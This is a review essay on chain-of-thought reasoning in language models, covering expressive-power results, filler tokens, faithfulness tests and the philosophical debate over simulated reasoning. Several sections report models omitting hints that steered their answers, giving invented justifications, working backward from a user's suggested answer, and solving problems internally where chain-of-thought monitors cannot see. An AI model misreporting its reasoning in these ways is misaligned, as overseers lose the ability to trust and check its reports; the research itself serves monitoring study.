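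In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove how much the number of tokens the model writes matters as the input length n grows.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no known practical example |
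| About n | Any task that requires tracking a limited number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to a polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer can simulate any computer program if the number of tokens is unlimited, according to the literature summary in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Several of these separations rest on conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. The positive results also use idealised attention, a slightly altered network design and weights chosen for the purpose, so they don't show that training would find such weights. The limits apply to inputs that grow indefinitely, but the pens problem has two steps and PaLM has over a hundred layers, so depth alone can't explain why a model of that size fails to answer immediately. The argument is much stronger for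 long proofs, programs and searches than for the problems where researchers first noticed the effect.

### Dots in place of steps

Extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain why steps help. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write only dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. This allowed extra computation without meaningful steps, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same as with no steps.

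Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that producing an answer after a row of dots can help a network trained to use them. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a short row of digits and only the last digit of each sum counts. With 12 items, the network was right 100% of the time after a row of dots, but only 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing.

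The dots help because the network can use the activations at each one as working space. It can add a different pair of items at each dot, and later layers can check whether a third item completes any of the sums. But this all happens in parallel, and since the next token is always another dot, it carries no result back to the first layer. The dots therefore add width but no serial depth, and a transformer with a polynomial number of them still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

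The network learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples showed the pairwise sums written out in the same parallel order. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%, no better than when the network answered immediately. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on the result of an earlier one didn't help either. Most human reasoning has that form, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

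That prediction no longer holds for some larger models. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and about a trillion weights, without any special training. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% when dots or a counting sequence came between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Putting the same filler before the question didn't help, as we would expect if the model uses those positions to work on a question it has already read. But Qwen 3, with 480 billion weights, improved slightly on a task about letters and not at all on addition.

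To check that the filler positions carried information, Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the dots from one question's run into another's. The two questions added the same number to different facts. In the second question's run, the copied activations moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

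These results weaken Wei and colleagues' conclusion that extra computation contributes nothing, which may have been true only of the models they tested. But dots are still not equivalent to written steps. When Brauer and colleagues decoded the activations on the equations task, they found the intermediate values spread across the dots, appearing through the layers in much the same order as in a single pass without dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down, so the model could start its next pass from that value.

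### Facts that rarely occur together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) look for the explanation in the training text. One of their examples is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France with the climate of its capital. A model may therefore have learned both links well but not how to combine them. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets it use the links it knows.

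In symbols, suppose A and C rarely occur together but both often occur with B. If A tells us nothing more about C once B is known, then

p(C | A) = Σ_B p(C | B) × p(B | A)

This is the same sum over chains, with B as the written step. Prystawski and colleagues prove that for a simple row of variables, where only neighbours occur together in training, estimating through the intermediate variables has less bias than estimating directly.

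The researchers also trained small transformers on samples from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training sample showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. When the transformers estimated one variable in such a pair directly from the other, their estimates tended toward that variable's overall frequency, as if the observed variable were irrelevant. The estimates improved greatly when the transformers first selected and generated other variables, and the researchers averaged over ten such chains.

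The controls make this good evidence that the structure of the data matters. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, steps gave no substantial benefit. Steps also didn't help when the clusters contained variables that had little influence on one another, because the transformers had no reliable links to chain together. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help even with the right kind of data, which counts against extra computation as the explanation in this experiment. For pairs that had occurred together in training, immediate estimates were already almost perfect.

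How far this extends to large language models is less certain. The experiment used simple variables and a ten-layer network, and natural questions rarely come with such a clear set of intermediate facts. It also averaged over ten chains, which removes random variation that a user reading only one would see. Prystawski and colleagues say that their account fits a bare request for steps better than it fits demonstrations with worked reasoning. The account can still extend to arithmetic, since a new word problem has never appeared with its answer in the training data, but "84 − 38 = 46" may well have.

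### A kind of text in which answers are right

On the imitation view, a request for steps might help by making the text resemble a worked solution, and people who show their work are more likely to be right than people who give only a number. The wording of the request matters. On MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues got 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." An irrelevant "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly below the score for the question alone. But the successful phrases also produced reasoning, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the style and how much from the steps.

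The phrase does have some direct effect as context, since Oyama and colleagues found that it shifts the probabilities of fixed responses even when the model writes no reasoning. But this shift doesn't necessarily make the right answer more likely.

Another control by Wei and colleagues counts against style as the main cause. They put the reasoning in each demonstration after the answer instead of before it. These demonstrations imply an equally careful author and contain the same knowledge, but the model has to answer before it writes any steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning in the demonstrations.

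*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the style explanation a little more support. It estimates the chance of a correct final answer from each point in a response. This chance was high from the first step onward in 24% of responses with a model's thinking mode off, and in 61% with it on. Much of the improvement therefore appears before any decisive step, as it would if thinking mode selected a better kind of text. But the estimate assumes the model keeps writing, so the later steps may still be necessary.

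### Demonstrations with invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested how much the content of the reasoning in a prompt's examples matters. In one example problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many remain after they eat 35. The valid steps add 32 and 42 and subtract 35. The invalid steps subtract 32 from 42, add 35, and subtract an unexplained 6, which also gives the correct answer, 39. The table shows accuracy for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K.

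| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers without steps | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps with their numbers and wording out of order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues say that invalid steps retain 80% to 90% of the performance of valid ones, but this compares total scores. Measured from the 15.4% baseline, invalid steps keep about 73% of the gain on GSM8K, and about 76% on a set of questions that combine facts. They are clearly worse than valid steps, but far better than steps that are irrelevant or out of order.

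As with random labels, the demonstrations seem mostly to show the model what kind of text to produce. When the model got the right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own chain was almost always sound, so the results don't show that its steps can be nonsense. In terms of the sum, the demonstrations influence which chains the model is likely to write, and a model that can already solve such problems can write good chains even after bad examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model acquired most of this ability in pretraining. A model without that ability might depend more on valid examples, and an unfamiliar procedure would be a harder test than school arithmetic.

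### Steps outside the training distribution

If a prompt mainly elicits a familiar form of reasoning, the reasoning should become unreliable when the problem is unfamiliar. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on artificial tasks that transform strings of letters. They then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt. Written steps worked well on problems like those in training but broke down under moderate changes. The researchers conclude that the steps reproduce patterns from the training data and are not general reasoning.

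The experiment shows that a network can learn to write convincing steps without learning a method that extends to new cases. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of large models. Gibson and colleagues' small networks also failed on new sequences, but not when their training was varied enough. In the work on dots, a small transformer acquired an ability only through special training, but much larger models later showed it without that training. Any learned predictor also tends to get worse on unfamiliar material, so a fair test would have to show that, as the material becomes less familiar, answers given after written steps get worse faster than immediate answers do.

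## Whether the displayed reasoning produces the answer

Written steps can raise accuracy because they become part of the context for the answer. But a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a chain of thought led to the answer below it. The answer may have been fixed before the model wrote the first step, or it may depend on something the steps never mention. This matters because developers now commonly have one model review another's chain of thought or actions for undesirable behaviour, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

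### Three separate claims

Critics of displayed reasoning make three claims and often cite evidence for one as if it supported another. The idle-text claim is that the text doesn't cause the answer, so the model would have given the same answer without it. The misreporting claim is that the text gives a false or incomplete account of what caused the answer. The no-reasoning claim is that nothing in the system counts as reasoning, whatever the text looks like.

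Text can misreport a cause without being idle. Write h for a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the answer is probably A, and z for a chain of thought. Then

p(answer | question, h) = Σ_z p(z | question, h) × p(answer | question, h, z)

The reasoning text has no effect on the answer if the last factor is the same for every chain. But a hint can also affect the answer through the other factor, by changing which chains the model is likely to write.

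Suppose a question has two options, A and C. Without a hint in the prompt, 30% of the model's chains of thought argue for A and 70% for C, and each chain leads to the option it argues for 95% of the time. The probability that the model answers A is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32. If a hint raises the share of chains that argue for A to 80%, the probability of A rises to 0.77. This can happen even if no chain mentions the hint. In that case, the written reasoning still causes the answer, but it omits the hint's influence on which option the model argued for.

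Conversely, a model could finish a calculation internally and then write an accurate account of it that played no part in producing the answer. Neither case settles whether the model reasoned, just as a mathematician who misremembers how she found a proof may still have reasoned her way to it.

| Test | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Add a hint to the prompt and look for it in the text | Misreporting |
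| Cut the chain short or put mistakes in it | Idle text |
| Trace the computation inside the network and compare it with the model's account | Misreporting |
| Predict the answer from the activations before the text reveals it | Idle text, indirectly |
| Have the model solve hard problems without writing any steps | No reasoning |

### Hints that the text leaves out

The best-known early evidence of misreporting comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 difficult tasks. They biased the prompts either by reordering the options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A), or by having the user suggest an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, because the models often switched to the answer the bias favoured. Of 426 explanations that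 supported such answers, only one mentioned the bias.

The explanations changed along with the answers. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With an unbiased prompt, it wrote that the phrase refers to part of a football pitch and answered that the sentence was plausible. With a biased prompt, it attributed the phrase to other sports and answered that the sentence was implausible. These results are strong evidence that the explanations misreport how the model reached its answers, but they don't show that the written reasoning had no effect on those answers. The bias may have led the model to write a bad argument, which may then have led to the wrong answer, as in the example with options A and C.

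Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They compared answers to the same question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocuous, such as a user's suggestion, and others were answers the model appeared to have obtained improperly. For only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

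These rates are far above one in 426, though the hints and scoring differed. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than chains that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding a model for correct answers made its chains mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU's exam questions and 20% on GPQA's harder, graduate-level science questions.

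An omission is a less serious fault than a false statement, and a hint may sometimes only decide between two answers that were already likely without it. These tests also cover only influences that the researchers planted, so they can't measure how often the displayed reasoning leaves out influences in ordinary use, when nobody knows what to look for.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

To test whether the displayed reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought off partway and asked the model to answer immediately. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same regardless of these changes, the model probably didn't depend on the chain.

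How much the same model depended on its written steps varied greatly between tasks. Writing a chain of thought changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions. On the same task, larger models tended to depend on their chains less than smaller ones did, as we would expect if they could answer more of the questions immediately.

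A changed answer is better evidence about whether a model uses its displayed reasoning than an unchanged one. If inserting a wrong step changes the answer, the model must have used that step or something that followed from it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake in later text. Recent large models lose little accuracy when researchers insert arithmetic mistakes, and such corrections could explain some of that. A model may also be able to reach the answer either through the text or without it. Cutting off the text would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model normally used it.

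### Addition by two routes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of how it did a calculation with how it actually did it. They approximated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. A feature might respond to numbers that end in 6, for example. They traced how features affected one another and the output, then checked some of these connections by suppressing features in the original model and measuring how its output changed.

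When the model adds 36 and 59, the features form two parallel routes. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. The two results combine near the output to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens column.

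This is clear evidence of misreporting, because the description includes a step that the traced computation doesn't contain. It has no bearing on the idle-text claim, since the model gave its answer before it wrote the explanation. The description and the computation probably differ because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, as the imitation account would predict, but learned to add by whatever internal method predicted sums well, and pretraining doesn't require the two to match.

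In another case from the same study, the misleading text came before the answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model can't compute such a cosine internally, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which makes the product 4. The traced features indicate that the model worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would produce it. The written 0.8 did help produce the final answer, but the text misleadingly presented it as the result of a calculation. On an easier problem, with a square root in place of the cosine, the internal steps matched the written ones.

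Tracing features is the most direct way to compare a text with the computation that produced it, but it has been practical only for short examples. The interpretable network only approximates the original, so some of the original's computation doesn't appear in the traced routes.

### Three ways to find the answer early

In a long chain of thought, the answer may become fixed internally well before the text gives a final answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a chain performative when a model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), using four-option questions from corrected versions of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 especially hard science questions.

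At many points along each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

1. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, read the activations of one layer at every position up to that point. It learned which positions to weight most heavily.
2. For a forced answer, the researchers cut the chain off, ended the model's reasoning and supplied the opening of the answer. They then read off the probabilities of the four letters.
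3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer that the first model seemed to be heading for. Its instructions told it not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no sign of a preference.

All three methods predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct, so the probe tests how early that answer is settled.

The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted 88% of the final answers on MMLU questions it hadn't been trained on, averaged over all positions. A probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, about the same as guessing, so the best probe was evidently reading information from the activations and not working out the answers itself. A simpler probe that read a single position reached 32%. The information seems to be concentrated at certain tokens, and a probe has to combine many positions to find it.

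On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at the start, and all three methods improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning on MMLU is performative and that the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is mostly genuine. A model can answer most MMLU questions from memory, while GPQA questions usually require several steps.

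On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence never changed during this process.

### Measuring the gap

To compare tasks, the researchers measured how much faster one method improves than another. They plotted the accuracy of each method against the position in the chain, smoothed the curves and divided them into segments of 5%. In each segment they took

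gap in slope = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

and then averaged the results. They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe.

Suppose position runs from 0 at the start of the chain to 1 at the end. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95, its slope is 0.10. If the reader's accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.95, its slope is 0.80, so the gap in slope is 0.70. In this case, the extra text gives the reader information that the activations already contained. If both accuracies had risen by 0.55, the gap would be zero, which is what we would expect if each new step gave the model and the reader about the same amount of information. These figures are invented, and the measured ones are below.

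| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The 0.417 figure is a difference between slopes, not a 42-point difference in accuracy, and it can miss a large gap in accuracy. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.95 while the reader's rose from 0.20 to 0.55, the probe would be 40 points ahead throughout, but the difference in slope would be zero. Interpreting the result therefore also requires the starting accuracies, and the researchers rely on both measures.

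The results on the two sets of questions differ very sharply for DeepSeek-R1 but much less for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU. GPT-OSS also wrote fewer steps, which made its curves noisier. The probes were trained only on MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond they predicted 68% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 51% of GPT-OSS's. Both models seem to do more genuine reasoning on hard questions, but the claim that the text keeps pace with the activations is well supported only for DeepSeek-R1.

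Part of the gap on MMLU may come from how cautious the reader was. Its instructions were to treat a survey of the options as neutral, so a model that surveys the options before committing will score as performative even if it is checking an answer it could still change. Probes are also limited because activations can contain information that the model never uses. Forced answers are therefore better evidence about the claim that the text is idle, since they come from the model itself. When a forced answer early in the chain matches the final one, the remaining text wasn't needed to reach that answer, although it might have caught a mistake in another case.

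Performative text can also be skipped. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. Even on these harder questions, much of the text came after the answer was fairly settled.

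The pattern depends on the model as well as the question. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses, the probes were less accurate at the start of the chain on the same MMLU questions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, their accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. A small model may need to work through a question that the full model can answer from memory. Lanham and colleagues had found the same tendency in much older models by cutting the reasoning short.

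Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the finding in *Reasoning Theater*, because a model may depend on its written steps to answer a hard question and still not mention the hint that steered those steps. Reasoning that is genuine in the sense of *Reasoning Theater* can therefore be unfaithful.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that training explains much of this. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards a correct final answer. A chain that is on topic and mostly true usually helps a model reach one, so models write such chains. There is no comparable reward for being brief or for giving the answer as soon as it is settled. They acknowledge that this explains performative reasoning better than it explains the invented justifications that Turpin and colleagues found.

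### What backtracking indicates

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider" and then change direction. These phrases could be a habit picked up in training that doesn't reflect a change of belief. If so, they should be about as common in reasoning chains where the model's confidence in its answer stayed high throughout as in other chains.

The researchers therefore selected the responses in which the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%. This was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to MMLU questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash separately labelled the changes of direction in the text.

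| Event, per 1,000 steps | Confident throughout | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering an earlier step | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realisation | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking to correct a mistake | 1 | 3 |

All three were at least twice as common when the model was less confident. For GPT-OSS, the rate nearly doubled, from 53 events per 1,000 steps in the confident responses to 96 in the others. The phrases therefore carry information about the model's internal state. In one response to a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident of an answer that would be right in version 2 of the language. At step 38, the text changed to recognize that the question was about version 3, and the probe's prediction changed too.

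The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that such events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The table doesn't support this, because confident responses contain these events at nearly half the rate of other responses.

The timing is also unclear. If each change of direction marked a change of belief, the two should occur close together. The researchers looked for shifts of 20% in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of each change of direction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsidering was about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, which suggests that the belief changes before the text shows it. On GPQA-Diamond this relation disappeared, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. The results also varied considerably with the window length and threshold. So backtracking is reasonable evidence that a model was unsure about a question, but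 weak evidence that its belief changed at that step. Difficulty may explain part of the relation, since a hard question could both lower a model's confidence and make its language more hesitant.

### Hard problems without written steps

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything doesn't need a chain of thought to reach the answer. Until recently this applied mostly to easy questions. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of newer models, including some in which the models had to answer mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way were estimated to take such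 students about six minutes.

The ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to come largely from pretraining. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models whose base model has lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is the exponential of the average penalty −log p(token). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

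One plausible reason is that people often write down a result without the work behind it. To predict the result well, a model has to do some of that work before it produces the next token. Better prediction would then require more internal computation, although a correlation between perplexity and this ability can't show that this is the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that some changes to a network's design can also help. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The loop can supply some of the serial computation that written steps otherwise provide.

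These findings are evidence against the view that a model reasons only by writing. The model may still rely on the text when it does write, just as a person who can multiply two numbers mentally may still rely on paper when it is available. But together with the results on MMLU, the findings suggest that as models solve harder problems internally, their written reasoning will become performative rather than genuine on more questions. They should settle on an answer early to questions for which they once depended on written steps. The newest models may already do this on GPQA-Diamond, though *Reasoning Theater* tested none of them.

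### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

The dispute over whether language models reason is partly about facts and partly about what "reasoning" means. In *From Consumption to Reflection*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) defend a strong form of the claim that models do not reason. They argue that a model computes its answer in a fast, associative pass and only then writes the steps as a justification. On their account, a model asked to show its reasoning about why the sky is blue arrives at "Rayleigh scattering" immediately. Asking for two steps or ten, or for the style of a physicist, changes the explanation but not the answer. They conclude that the displayed reasoning is for the human reader and that no reasoning takes place in the model.

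Their example is convincing for questions like this one, which a model can answer from memory. *Reasoning Theater* found much the same on MMLU. But Rosenbacke and colleagues also claim that removing or altering the explanation has little effect on accuracy, which isn't true in general. Lanham and colleagues found that the written reasoning often changed the answers to algebra problems, and *Reasoning Theater* found that on GPQA-Diamond the answers emerged only as the text went on. Written steps also produce large gains on school mathematics.

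The argument by Rosenbacke and colleagues also has a gap. Even if every answer did come from a pass through the network before the text, that would show only that the text plays no part in producing the answer. The pass itself could still involve reasoning, and ruling that out requires a further premise about what the network does internally. They compare the pass to the quick, intuitive thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted with slow deliberation, but that comparison is harder to maintain for a model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing anything.

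Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take the opposite side. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, tests the steps it has written, and builds on them. If this produces information the model didn't have before, they say, then imitating reasoning is one way of reasoning. They reject Bender and colleagues' (2021) description of language models as "stochastic parrots" because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances.

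An old comparison from the philosophy of mind contrasts a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, with a simulated addition, which produces a real sum. Kempt and Lavie hold that reasoning is like addition, so anything that reliably goes through the steps is reasoning. Their opponents hold that reasoning also requires something the steps don't supply.

One proposed requirement for reasoning is an understanding of causes. Felin and Holweg (2024), as discussed by Kempt and Lavie, argue that people have theories about what causes what, and can therefore rule out some events as impossible. On this view, a model trained on text has only statistical associations, and can be misled when two situations are described in similar words but differ in their causes. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people don't reason like Newton most of the time either. People often solve practical problems with rules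 of thumb whose basis they couldn't explain, and children learn to reason partly by copying others. Kempt and Lavie argue that if these count as reasoning, then reasoning can't require a full grasp of the underlying principles.

They also consider the possibility that the written steps are a readable version of symbolic reasoning inside the network. Displayed reasoning would then be faithful by its nature, but they think this is implausible in many cases and leave the general question open. The addition study gives a specific reason for doubt, since the model's description didn't match its computation. Their own position doesn't require a match, because they hold that the behaviour of writing and using the steps is enough.

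Their position therefore depends on the model using the text it writes. In a performative chain, the model writes out steps but solves the problem without them. By their own standard, such a chain would seem to be only an imitation of reasoning, and any reasoning must have occurred before it. Their account fits GPQA-Diamond much better than MMLU.

Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is brittle. It lacks common sense, one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and unsuitable inputs easily cause errors. Critics can take this brittleness as a sign that real reasoning is missing, while Kempt and Lavie treat it as a limitation of a different kind of reasoning. More experiments won't settle which description is right, but they can show how often a model's answers depend on its steps and how well it copes with unfamiliar problems, which is what matters for most practical questions.

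### What a checked proof shows

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and computer programs checked the proofs. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so they reject an invalid argument even if it is fluently written. The AI systems also couldn't have copied the proofs from their training data, because no proof existed.

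This is the strongest evidence against the claim that such systems don't reason, if that claim is about what they can do. By Kempt and Lavie's definition, a system that produces a valid proof of an open theorem has reasoned. Someone who thinks reasoning requires conscious understanding can still deny that the system reasoned, but would have to accept that a system without such understanding can do some of the most demanding intellectual work. The evidence concerns the whole system, which may include many runs of a model and a checker that rejects failed attempts, so it doesn't show that any single chain of thought would have succeeded.

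A checked proof provides much less evidence about the visible text, because the checker examines only the finished proof, not how the system found it. A model could write pages of exploration that contain mistakes, find the decisive idea in a computation that the text doesn't mention, and still produce a valid proof. Mathematicians' papers also usually present the finished argument without the guesses and failed attempts that led to it.

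Some of the text in a long search for a proof is probably necessary, because the system has to store intermediate results somewhere between passes through the network, and the text is the obvious place. But the system can need a stored result even if the sentences around it misdescribe how the system got it. To check those sentences, researchers would have to change the text while the system was still working, or trace the computation that produced it, as they did for the much simpler problem of adding 36 and 59.
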